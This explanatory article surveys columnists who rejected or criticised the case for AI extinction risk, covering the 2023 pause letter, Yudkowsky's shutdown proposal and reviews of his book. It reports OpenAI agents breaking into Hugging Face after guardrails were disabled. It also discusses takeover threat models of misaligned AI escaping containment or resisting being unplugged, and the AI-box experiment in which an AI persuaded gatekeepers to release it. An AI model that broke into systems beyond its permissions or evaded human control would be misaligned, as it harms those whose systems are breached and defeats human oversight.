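# Newspaper columnists who rejected or criticised the case for AI doom

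## Who are the sceptical columnists, and what argument were they answering?

Since the spring of 2023, some newspaper columnists, most of them American or British, have rejected or criticised the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, had already been writing about the claim for years. It reached the opinion pages after OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had brought AI to wide public attention and well-known scientists and executives began signing warnings. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their strongest systems for six months. In May, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk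 of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among them. Later warnings prompted more columns, above all in September 2026, when a former and a current employee of Anthropic, another leading AI company, said publicly that AI could kill everyone.

The sceptics have little in common besides their doubts about the case for AI doom. One is an economist who expects AI to make humanity safer. Several are critics of the technology industry who distrust what its executives say about their products. Others are conservatives who see AI doom as another in a long line of predictions that the world will end.

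### Columns, editorials and guest essays

A regular column is a signed opinion piece by a writer with a recurring slot, and it gives only that writer's view. An editorial is unsigned because it gives the view of the paper's editorial board. A guest essay comes from an outsider. The *Daily Herald* of Everett, Washington, labels its headlines to distinguish them, with "Editorial:" for its own board's pieces and "Comment:" for pieces such as Parmy Olson's *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself*, a Bloomberg Opinion column of June 2023. The *New York Times* ran a guest essay on the dispute over AI risk by Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, which Schneier on Security reprinted in October 2023 as *AI Risks*. Schneier and Sanders divided the people in the dispute into doomsayers, reformers who care about present harms, and "warriors" who think about national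 security.

The distinction between columnists and guest essayists matters here because columnists return to a subject, so readers can compare what a columnist wrote in 2023 with what the same person wrote in 2026. Guest essayists often publish only one piece.

Many columns also appear in more than one place. Some are syndicated, meaning they are sold to other papers. Olson's piece for Bloomberg ran in a local daily in Washington State, and a column by her colleague Tyler Cowen ran in the Bangkok Post with a Bloomberg copyright line. The receiving paper often writes its own headline, and authors also change headlines when they repost their work. On 26 November 2023 the *Observer*, a British Sunday paper, ran a column by Kenan Malik under a headline that began "AI doesn't cause harm by itself". A few days later the same text appeared on his website as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation*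 (2023). Anyone who searches by title could mistake it for two columns, and a headline is a poor guide to what a columnist argued.

### The doom argument

The argument that these writers were answering has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Companies are likely to build AI that is more capable than humans.
2. Such an AI may pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. An AI with unintended goals and superior abilities could gain the means to kill or permanently disempower humanity, and could have reason to use them.
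4. People would fail to contain, correct or stop it in time.

Conclusion: there is a serious chance that advanced AI will end human life, or end human control over the future.

Premise 1 often comes with a claim about speed. In *Will AI destroy humanity?* (2026), Rich Lowry, a conservative columnist who rejects the argument, gives a fair description of the worry that one of the most capable models, called frontier models, will start to develop new AI, which will develop better AI in turn. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Premise 2 is known as misalignment, which a commentary on the website Point of View puts first among Yudkowsky's concerns. A misaligned AI need not be malicious. In *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), the historian Niall Ferguson, a columnist who took the danger seriously, gave the example of an AI that is told to halt climate change and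 concludes that the best solution is to annihilate *Homo sapiens*. "Doomer" is the common label, often a hostile one, for someone who gives this argument substantial weight.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, so its probability is the product of their probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier premises hold. Giving every premise 80 per cent yields about 41 per cent, and giving each 50 per cent yields about 6 per cent. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who spoke out in September 2026, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent chance would correspond to roughly 56 per cent for each premise. A sceptic therefore needs to rebut only one premise, but must show that it is very unlikely to be true. Moderate doubt about all four still leaves a 6 per cent chance that everyone dies, which is too high to be reassuring.

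The calculation covers only an AI that acts on its own goals. Lowry points out that a terrorist using AI to design a virus is a different scenario. Someone could reject all four premises and still fear such an attack.

Columnists have disputed every step of the argument. Andy Kessler of the *Wall Street Journal* disputed premise 1 in a column that National Review's *AI* excerpted. He argued that computers win in worlds with defined rules, such as chess and Go, and that life has no such rules. He calculated that a machine would need more than 10 to the power of 100,000 moves to emulate the 35,000 conscious decisions that humans are estimated to make each day. This calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts possible orderings of those decisions, and people don't go through every ordering to get through a day. The program that beat a human at Go, which Kessler mentions,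 did not play out every possible game either.

The columnists pay less attention to premise 2. Cowen wrote in November 2023 that he was optimistic about aligning AI with human interests, but he gave no reasons and turned to objections he considered more fundamental. Michael Hiltzik, a longtime *Los Angeles Times* columnist, came closer to addressing the premise in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). OpenAI's bots had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Hiltzik wrote that this happened because OpenAI had deliberately switched off the guardrails that would have prevented it. He reasonably blames the humans, but his explanation does not show that they intended what the bots did, and careless supervision is part of what premise 4 predicts.

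Lowry concentrates on premises 3 and 4. To kill everyone, he argues, a hostile AI would have to do something physical, such as launch missiles, build robots or release a virus, and if it has no physical means then people can unplug it. It is reasonable to ask for a mechanism, but he weakens his argument a few sentences later by saying that future societies will need safeguards to protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories from AI-enabled cyberattacks. If hackers with AI could reach those systems, it is hard to see why an AI acting alone never could. Another *Wall Street Journal* columnist, in a piece that To Vima reprinted without a byline, expected AI to be tested in ordinary use before anyone relies on it where failure would be dangerous, just as an electric switch works millions of times in ordinary use before anyone puts it in a nuclear power plant. That answers premise 4 only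 if the owners of AI wait for the test results and the system behaves the same way after testing as it did during it.

### Four kinds of sceptic

Free-market writers mostly fear the measures proposed against AI risk. Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is the leading example. He became a columnist at Bloomberg View, later Bloomberg Opinion, in July 2016 (Roush, 2016, *Cowen joins Bloomberg View as columnist*), and left for *The Free Press*, an online publication, in April 2025. His column on the May 2023 statement, *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, is mainly about political tactics. In November 2023 he argued more broadly that AI is more likely to lower the total risk to humanity than to raise it, because better science helps against the other dangers. He compared AI to the printing press and electricity, saying that both had misuses but that stopping or slowing them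 would have been a mistake. In March 2026 *The Free Press* published his "How to Lose the AI Arms Race".

The technology critics among the columnists distrust the AI companies. Olson, who covers technology for Bloomberg Opinion and previously reported for the *Wall Street Journal* and *Forbes*, treats extinction talk in her June 2023 column as useful to the firms that engage in it. Brian Merchant had made a similar case in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), published on 31 March, which he says was the same week as the pause letter. Hendrix (2023), in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, introduced him as the paper's technology columnist. Hiltzik is also in this group, and his October 2026 column contrasts the talk of extinction with job losses and the environmental damage from data centres.

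Conservative and libertarian writers see the warnings as one more false alarm. Cal Thomas, whose column the Tribune Content Agency syndicates, listed failed prophecies in The Patriot Post's *Will AI Cause Doomsday?* (2026), from Halley's Comet in 1910 to a hen in Leeds whose eggs supposedly announced the return of Christ. He conceded that caution about AI seems sensible. Toby Young, a Conservative peer who writes the *Spectator*'s "No sacred cows" column, presented the AI alarm as a successor to the climate one in *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026). The New World, a British paper unsympathetic to him, mocked the comparison. Lowry also belongs in this group, though he worries as much about China as about hysteria.

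Two pieces published outside regular newspaper columns make a similar argument. Andrew Orlowski, then a weekly *Telegraph* columnist, called speculation about killer AI "a bit like QAnon for posh people" in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023), an essay for the online magazine *spiked*. Michael Lind's *UnHerd* article, *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026), makes the comparison in its headline.

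Critics on the left complain that the story of AI doom serves capital. Malik, who put this most clearly among the regular columnists, argued that people with economic and political power have good reason to describe problems as technological and as lying in the future, because that draws attention away from a society in which a few already exercise power over the many. Two left-wing articles from September 2026, neither a regular column, express the same view more combatively. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) puts present damage first, and Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation.

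The groups overlap, and Malik could also be counted among the technology critics. But they disagree about who benefits from the alarm. Young thinks it creates jobs for regulators, ethicists and think-tank staff, while Olson thinks it helps AI companies distract regulators from the companies' present conduct. Both could be partly right, since different people can benefit from the same alarm, but their columns give quite different accounts of what the warnings are for.

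### Three positions that columns run together

A columnist who dismisses AI doom may mean that the risk is negligible, that the risk is real but the proposed remedy is worse, or that the people warning of it are acting in bad faith, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Hiltzik dismisses the risk as negligible about as flatly as anyone, saying that AI "is not poised to extinguish humankind". Denials like this often apply only to a limited period, which is easy to miss. In June 2023 Cowen said he saw no extinction risk in "the current trajectory" of AI systems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who writes a newsletter and not a newspaper column, told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026) not to worry about that particular scenario. Neither statement rules out a later catastrophe, and the doom argument does not depend on a date.

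Someone who thinks the remedy is worse than the risk need not dispute any of the four premises. Cowen wrote in November 2023 that "zero" is obviously the wrong answer when people ask for the probability that AI poses a truly existential risk. He based his case on comparing AI with the other dangers humanity faces, and admitted that nobody has a scientific way to measure whether AI raises or lowers the total. Lowry takes the same position as a fallback, arguing that even on an alarmist view of the risks, Americans could not trust a deal with China to slow research down. Answering either of them would require evidence that a pause or a law would reduce the danger, rather than more proof that AI is dangerous.

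The charge of bad faith concerns people's motives, and it can be true even if the premises of the case for AI doom are also true, since a company can profit from an accurate warning. The charge also applies to only some of the people giving warnings. Merchant directed his version at OpenAI and its executives, and Olson wrote that she had "no issue" with the computer scientists who have long worked on aligning AI with human values. Cowen credited the signers of the May 2023 statement with "apparent sincerity" but criticised their political judgement.

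A columnist can take all three positions in a single column, and a reply to one does not answer the others. Young, for example, says that the kind of AI people fear is a long way off, that more red tape would favour big incumbents over start-ups, and that the alarm is an "elite boondoggle".

### The events that prompted the columns

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the pause letter.
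- March 2023: Yudkowsky predicts doom in *Time* magazine, and Ferguson devotes a column to him.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, releases the one-sentence extinction statement.
- June 2023: News outlets report that a military drone attacked its operator, which turns out to be a thought experiment.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first global AI Safety Summit.
- November 2023: OpenAI fires its chief executive, Sam Altman, and rehires him within days.
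- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- May 2026: Young reviews *Chasing Utopia*, a documentary about the warnings of the former Google executive Mo Gawdat.
- Early September 2026: Jacob Coxon, who has just left Anthropic, warns that AI companies are "gambling with our lives", and Hubinger backs him.
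- 12–13 September 2026: President Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson respond to the warnings, and Trump then says that existing protections are enough.
- 29 September 2026: Reuters and the *Financial Times* report that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus mentions "existential risks to humanity".
- By early October 2026: Columnists are also arguing over the Hugging Face breach and other hacks by AI systems.
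- 23 November 2026: *Quillette* publishes a long essay against doomerism by the psychologist Steven Pinker, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

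## Why did columnists oppose the six-month pause proposed in 2023?

The sceptics were responding to a specific proposal in the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". By 5 May more than 27,000 people had signed.

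The proposed pause was fairly narrow. Companies could go on selling their existing chatbots and training models no stronger than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, posted on 31 March 2023, said the organisers were addressing "a very small pool of actors" and suggested setting the limit at a certain amount of computation per training run. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz counted at most four organisations that could train a model stronger than GPT-4 within the six months.

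The letter's signatories also wanted developers to build powerful AI only once people are "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable", and they set no date for meeting that condition. They called for policies including new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The two sides were often arguing about different proposals, because critics mostly attacked the condition and the policies while defenders mostly defended the six-month pause.

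### Cowen's case against the pause

In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (3 April 2023), Tyler Cowen argued that a slowdown would politicise AI development, damage American national security and perhaps drive talent out of some of the country's most innovative companies, while the delay "would accomplish very little". He expected even a voluntary pause to bring in regulators and Congress as soon as the labs announced it. He thought the delay could then go on indefinitely, because once politicians had polarised the issue, it would be unclear who would decide what proof was enough to let work resume.

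He quoted a later part of the column in *The game theory of an AI pause*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He asked what Israel or Japan would do if their most important ally paused work on AI. They might build their own GPT-like models, which would spread the technology to more countries, and he thought the signatories wanted to prevent that. He also considered a small company with an experiment under way and no working product. Six months of enforced idleness would hurt its prospects and "entrench the incumbents", even though it might be the company with good safety methods or a cure for cancer. He found little evidence that the signatories had considered such side effects, and joked that they might have argued better with another six months to prepare.

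### Politicians and the missing end date

Politicisation is a drawback only to someone who trusts the labs over politicians to make these decisions. The signatories did not, writing that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", so drawing the attention of Congress was part of their aim. Some conservatives agreed with them on this. Peggy Noonan of the *Wall Street Journal* endorsed the line in *A Six-Month AI Pause*, a column in which she argued for a longer pause. National Review's *AI Apocalypticism Is a Thinly Veiled Fund-Raising Pitch* welcomed the deference to elected lawmakers but attacked nearly everything else in the letter.

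Politicians took up the subject even though no pause took place. By 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a pause of his own, which Mittal, in *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, dismissed as a political slogan. A pause in 2023 might have started the political fight sooner, but it's hard to count the fight itself as a drawback of pausing.

Cowen's worry about indefinite extension is a better objection, and the letter's wording supports it. The signatories asked for a pause of "at least six months" but set no maximum and proposed no test for ending it. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked them when they thought anyone would know that it was safe to resume. Mowshowitz was glad that the letter existed, but his biggest worry was the burden of proof, which he thought was close to a ban in practice.

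Temporary bans sometimes become permanent. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany suspended nuclear power for what was meant to be three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. The Future of Life Institute pointed to a moratorium that ended. In the 1970s biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to write safety rules, and then resumed work under those rules. The biologists ran that moratorium themselves and could see what would end it. The labs would also have run the 2023 pause themselves, at least at first, but with much less idea of what would end it.

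Mowshowitz objected that Cowen, in a blog post written before the column, had treated a temporary pause as permanent because government programmes tend to last, even though this pause was not a government programme. That is partly right. A lab that stops voluntarily can restart at any time and has commercial reasons to, so a voluntary pause is more likely to collapse early than to last forever. But Mowshowitz also wrote that nobody was suggesting political enforcement of this first step, although the letter names a government moratorium as the fallback. The argument in Cowen's column also doesn't depend on the government starting the pause, because he expected the announcement alone to draw politicians in. Cowen's objection is therefore strong against a moratorium with no test for when to end it and weak against a voluntary pause with a fixed end date, and the signatories asked for something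 between the two.

### Small firms, talent and allies

The claim about small companies rests on a misreading of the proposal. A firm nowhere near having a product was almost certainly not training anything stronger than GPT-4, so it could have carried on while the pause held back the leaders. Mowshowitz had come across the opposite complaint, that a pause would let competitors catch up with OpenAI.

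Cowen's claim looks stronger for a long pause. As computing power gets cheaper, a limit fixed at GPT-4's level would restrict smaller and smaller firms each year. If audits and licences replaced the pause, large companies could absorb the cost more easily than start-ups. National Review's writer directed the criticism at this kind of regulation, where it fits better, warning that new agencies are especially prone to regulatory capture, in which regulated firms come to shape the rules.

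The talent drain depends on the length of the pause too. Over six months, engineers at the paused labs would still have had data to collect, existing models to improve and products to build, so few would have had much reason to resign. But if a pause lasted years, the researcher Nora Belrose predicted, the least safety-conscious researchers would go to work for labs in countries that had not paused, according to *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post about a debate on the subject. Her prediction applies only to pauses that leave some countries out. The signatories had asked for a pause that included every key actor, though they did not explain how to get it.

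Cowen's question about Israel and Japan is harder to answer. The Future of Life Institute maintained, without giving evidence, that six months was too short for others to catch up. Even if that is true, an ally might learn from a short pause that American models could become unavailable or stop improving for political reasons, and might want its own as insurance. But the letter would have let anyone train models up to GPT-4's level, so a Japanese equivalent of GPT-4 would have been allowed. The signatories would have had reason to regret such a model only if its builders then joined the race to build more powerful ones. Cowen raised this concern about allies in addition to the more familiar worry about China.

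The question about a cure for cancer applies to any pause, in proportion to its length. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a quarter of those deaths, and a six-month pause delays this by the full six months, about 7.5 million people would die whom AI would otherwise have saved. With eight billion people alive, a pause that lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save about the same number on average. The delayed benefits are therefore large enough to matter, but they are a decisive argument against a pause only if it would do almost nothing for safety, which is what Cowen believed.

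### Reason and National Review

Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, had objected first, on 30 March. In *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, Bailey (2023) focused on the proposal's undated condition that there be confidence AI's effects will be positive. He argued that this would require nearly perfect foresight, which people do not have, and listed failed predictions to support this. He also argued that people learn by trial and error, and that OpenAI was doing so by releasing weaker systems first and observing the results. He reworked the piece for the magazine's July issue as *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023), adding the economist Robin Hanson's point that it makes little sense to design controls for failures that nobody has yet seen.

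Bailey is right that the standard was too high. Mowshowitz similarly said that no new technology with wide effects on society could ever meet it. "Confident" is weaker than "certain", but "beyond a reasonable doubt" is almost as strong as "certain".

Trial and error is a weaker argument against the pause itself. The method works when people survive their errors and have time to learn from each one before the next trial. According to the doom argument, people would not survive the worst error, and the signatories complained that the race between labs left too little time to learn. Spending six months studying GPT-4 before building its successor would have been a slower form of trial and error. Bailey and the signatories quoted different parts of the same OpenAI statement. Bailey quoted Sam Altman's support for learning from "less powerful versions of the technology". The signatories quoted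 the suggestion that labs might at some point need independent review and a limit on the growth of computing power, and added that this point had come.

National Review's writer was more interested in money, and saw the letter as an appeal for bigger government and more public spending, a reason to be "reaching for your wallet". The signatories did ask for public funding, but their main request, a halt to a few training runs, would have cost taxpayers nothing. The writer also accused them of lacking humility about the future. That is unfair, because they wrote that AI "can pose" profound risks and put their most alarming scenarios as questions. The article's point about weapons is more substantial. AI-enabled arms could deter enemies, and a country that stops developing them gives up some deterrence, though the writer did not estimate how much it would lose in six months.

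In *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation* (Bloomberg Opinion, 2023), Bloomberg's editorial board reached a conclusion similar to Cowen's. Despite the headline, the editors saw little harm in a brief pause, but they feared it would grow into a general opposition to progress. They called the condition, which had no date attached, a recipe for stagnation.

### Other kinds of pause

Many people who feared extinction agreed with Cowen that six months would accomplish little. Alexander's post describes a debate held later in 2023 among people who all thought AI was dangerous. The organisers could not find one participant to defend what he calls a simple pause, in which AI companies just stop for about six months, even though many of the participants had signed the letter.

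Most of the participants thought the labs needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Another objection was that chips would keep improving during the pause, so companies would afterwards make one large jump instead of several small steps, an effect known as compute overhang. A third was that the companies that cared most about safety were the most likely to comply. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, refused to sign for similar reasons. In a book passage posted in *williamkiely's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, he asks who would have stopped apart from the signatories, and who would have monitored them.

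Bailey didn't use the compute overhang argument, though it would have been a good one for him, since a sudden jump in AI capabilities after a pause would give people less chance to learn from small errors. Mowshowitz thought six months was too short for an overhang to matter. He also expected almost no direct benefit from the pause, but he valued it as practice, because labs that had stopped together once might find it easier to do so again when stopping was more important.

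Alexander uses the term "surgical pause" for an attempt to get more out of the same amount of pause time. The leading lab stops just before it would build something dangerous, when researchers have the most advanced models to study, and stops for no longer than its lead allows. With a two-year lead, it could pause for a little under two years. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence similarly argues that the most important time to pause is when the next model could make humans obsolete.

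Most of Cowen's objections have little force against a pause of this kind. One company could pause alone, without a law, while small firms and allied governments continued as before. The pause also has a natural end, because the company's rivals are catching up. Its weakness is that nobody may recognise the moment to pause, or know how long the company's lead is. Bailey, National Review's writer and Bloomberg's editors did not raise that objection, because they treated a pause in April 2023 as the only kind available.

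Cowen's objections are much stronger against what Alexander calls a regulatory pause, in which governments halt frontier training until they have set up an agency to inspect new models, perhaps modelled on the American drug regulator. Congress would be involved from the start, the end date would depend on officials, and start-ups would have to pay for approval. Alexander concedes most of this. He writes that regulators do tend to prevent bad things, but that they prevent good things as well. He thinks losing those good things would be too great a sacrifice if AI's worst effect were more spam, but possibly worth it if AI could destroy the world.

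Judging whether such a pause is worthwhile requires some estimate of the danger from AI, as well as the side effects Cowen raised. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent. He was also wary of stopping for long, because he thought that without AI humanity faced a better than even chance of death or severe decline within a century. Cowen similarly thought that AI could lower the total risk to humanity, but he opposed even a short pause, whereas Alexander concluded that short, well-designed pauses could help a great deal.

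### No pause took place

None of the labs paused. On 30 March, Meyer (2023) noted in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had hardly responded. Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* that by June Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, was saying he had never thought anyone would agree to the pause.

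The pause never happened, so Cowen's predictions about its side effects remain untested, including how Japan would react to an American pause and whether Congress would extend it. It is also unknown whether the labs would have used the six months to write useful safety protocols.

Some opponents of later restrictions go further and point to the lack of disaster since the letter. *Data Center Myopathy*, an opinion piece published in Jewish World Review in April 2026, noted that six six-month periods had passed, that AI development had sped up, and that "Nothing fundamentally broke." This counts against anyone who expected the models of 2024 or 2025 to be fatal, but Mowshowitz, for one, thought in March 2023 that AI was unlikely to be so close to posing an existential threat. Three years without disaster are weak evidence against the doom argument in general. If the chance of extinction were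 10 per cent over a decade, spread evenly, humanity would have had about a 97 per cent chance of surviving the first three years.

The closest thing to a trial of a pause came after that article. According to Mittal, OpenAI paused model testing for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. This shows that a lab can stop for a short time and start again, but one company stopping one activity for two weeks is too small a case to show whether talent would leave or allies would build rival models.

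The Bloomberg editors feared that a modest request would grow into a larger one, and this has proved more accurate than most of the predictions, since Sanders and others later asked for more. But the letter may have had little to do with those later demands. AI improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, and some of the new support for slowing down came from inside the industry. Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, cited an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had refused to sign the letter in 2023.

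## How did opinion pages answer the calls to shut AI development down?

On 29 March 2023, as the pause letter was collecting its first signatures, TIME magazine published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had declined to sign it. He thought that a six-month pause would be better than none but too little, and that the letter understated the danger. He wanted governments to ban the training of powerful AI worldwide and indefinitely, and to back the ban with military force.

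### The argument in TIME

Yudkowsky expected that if anyone built an AI much smarter than humans under anything like present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He thought that people could in principle make an AI care about them, but that nobody knew how, and that they could not learn from a failed first attempt because it would kill them. An AI that did not care about people could kill them without hating them, simply to use their atoms for something else. They would lose a conflict with it as surely as a ten-year-old loses at chess to Stockfish 15, a leading chess program. The AI would not stay inside computers for long, because laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email to them.

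He said little about premise 1, that companies will build such an AI, except to warn that a lab might cross a critical line without noticing. On premise 4, that people would fail to stop it in time, he pointed out that OpenAI planned to have a future AI work out how to align AI, and that DeepMind had no plan. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long.

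All this makes the danger plausible, but Yudkowsky's short magazine essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, could not support his confidence that the death of everyone was "the obvious thing that would happen". Even some of his sympathisers noticed this, and when the essay was discussed on LessWrong, the forum he founded, one reader objected that no existing argument was rigorous enough to justify the claim without any stated uncertainty.

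The halt he proposed would cover governments and armies as well as companies. States would close the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power of any training run, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. He would have liked to exempt systems trained only on biology, but was ready to drop the exemption if it complicated matters.

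### What he wrote about airstrikes

Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

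He was therefore proposing that states should bomb a particular kind of building under a policy they had announced in advance. He did not specify the weapons, but on 31 March he explained that he meant conventional ones and still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. The nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the other country.

Critics paraphrased the passage with varying accuracy. Mike Solana's headline on the website Pirate Wires, *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, left out the treaty and the word "rogue". A blog post from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, added people to the targets by describing airstrikes against "rogue developers and data processing centers". VICE's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, was blunt but fairly accurate, since Yudkowsky did consider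 extinction by AI worse than nuclear war and did expect advanced AI to cause it. The worst paraphrase came more than two years later, when Gareth Watkins (2025), in the *New Statesman* article *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, recalled a proposal for "nuclear strikes on data centres". Yudkowsky had never made that proposal and had publicly denied making it.

Many critics said that Yudkowsky had called for violence. The LessWrong readers were divided. One saw only ordinary treaty enforcement. Another answered that the bombs would fall on a country that had never signed the treaty, and a third compared the proposal to calling for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Yudkowsky replied that law always rests on force and that the common meaning of "violence" excludes lawful force. He conceded that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and offered Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished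 Osirak reactor as a precedent. The precedent is weak because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas he wanted the threat to apply to nuclear powers too. The critics were right that he was advocating preventive war in some circumstances, but those who suggested that he wanted nuclear attacks were wrong.

### Ferguson and the dismissals of April 2023

Niall Ferguson took Yudkowsky's essay more seriously than any other regular columnist did in the weeks after it appeared. In his Bloomberg column of April 2023, which FA Magazine reprinted in full, he wrote that Yudkowsky was "not some random Cassandra" and was almost certainly right that nobody could devise an international framework for AI in six months. But he thought a complete freeze was about as likely to succeed as the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear research under international control, which the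 Soviet Union rejected. He also doubted that AI research could be stopped, because private companies now did most of it. By the latest count, they had produced 32 significant machine-learning models, against three from universities, and private investors had put $92 billion into AI in 2022.

Ferguson never mentioned the airstrikes, so his readers did not learn how Yudkowsky meant to deal with a country that refused to join the shutdown. He also replaced Yudkowsky's account of how AI would kill people with his own. He compared AI to an alien intelligence, but he worried most that people would use chatbots and fake content to drive one another into civil war, a form of human misuse that the doom argument does not cover.

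Ferguson also collected other people's dismissals. Matt Parlmer, the founder of a machine-tool firm, called Yudkowsky and his allies cultists who were out of their depth, and said that a shutdown would deprive sick people of medical breakthroughs. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of the *Atlantic*, told his staff that he had used AI to make a picture book for his nine-year-old and that the boy loved it. Tyler Cowen, arguing against the pause, asked how much anyone would have learned from suspending the development of social media for six months in 2006. According to Ferguson's summary, Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, argued that if responsible developers held back, worse people would build the technology. Parlmer's remark about medicine and the points from Cowen and Hoffman concern the drawbacks of stopping. None of the four, as Ferguson quoted them, gave a reason to think that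 a superhuman AI would be safe. Ferguson noticed part of the problem himself, observing that AI's defenders mostly admitted some risk and seemed to be heavily invested in the technology.

AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), by three members of a US Chamber of Commerce commission on AI, describes Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal in one sentence and says in the next that the pause most needed is one on "dystopian AI thinking". Its only other argument against his prediction is a later remark that humans are resilient and have overcome war, famine and disease. Yudkowsky had already tried to answer that point by saying that this time there would be no survivors to recover. The rest of the post argues against a pause on the grounds that medical and energy research might suffer and that existing laws already cover AI. It also warns that rivals would cheat, as the Soviet Union did on the treaty against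 biological weapons. Yudkowsky's airstrikes were meant to solve that problem. The three writers thus mocked his means of enforcing a treaty and then complained that treaties go unenforced, though a reader may well reject a treaty with or without enforcement.

Andrew Orlowski did dispute premise 1 in his December 2023 essay for *spiked*, calling artificial general intelligence a technology that "doesn't exist and may never exist". He cited research in which GPT-4 was wrong in 59 per cent of real clinical situations. That figure was a fair warning to hospitals in 2023, but weak evidence of what later models would be able to do. He also made fun of a British MP who had imagined a machine that could find new ways of copying itself and yet could not survive being unplugged. Orlowski overlooked that a program running on thousands of computers survives the loss of any one of them.

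### Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky made the argument at greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller he published in September 2025 with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The signed reviews came mostly from critics and specialist journalists, and few came from regular columnists. Reviewers disagreed, sometimes within one publication. In September The Spectator ran a favourable article by Paul Wood, who retold a 2002 experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and at least two human gatekeepers let it out. A month later the magazine printed a scathing review by James Ball.

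In his review *The end is nigh*, Ball (2025) accepted that AI had advanced faster than expected and that nobody fully understands how current models reason. He objected that the book jumps from those models to one that could easily kill everyone, without explaining how such an AI would come about (premise 1), why safeguards would inevitably fail (premise 4) or why people would necessarily die (premise 3). Ball asked for these missing arguments but offered no evidence that safeguards would hold, so his review gives little reason to think the danger is small. It does count against the certainty in the book's title, because showing that everyone dies requires all the premises to be close to certain, while showing a serious chance of extinction requires only that each be reasonably likely.

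Neil Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review for Reason, disputed premise 2. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Chilson objected that these are separate abilities, since an economist can understand a market without directing it. He argued that Yudkowsky and Soares need to prove that any sufficiently intelligent system will pursue its own goals, but instead assume it by including steering in the definition. He thought that language models only predict, and that the "agents" companies build from them get their goals and plans from conventional software that engineers write and understand.

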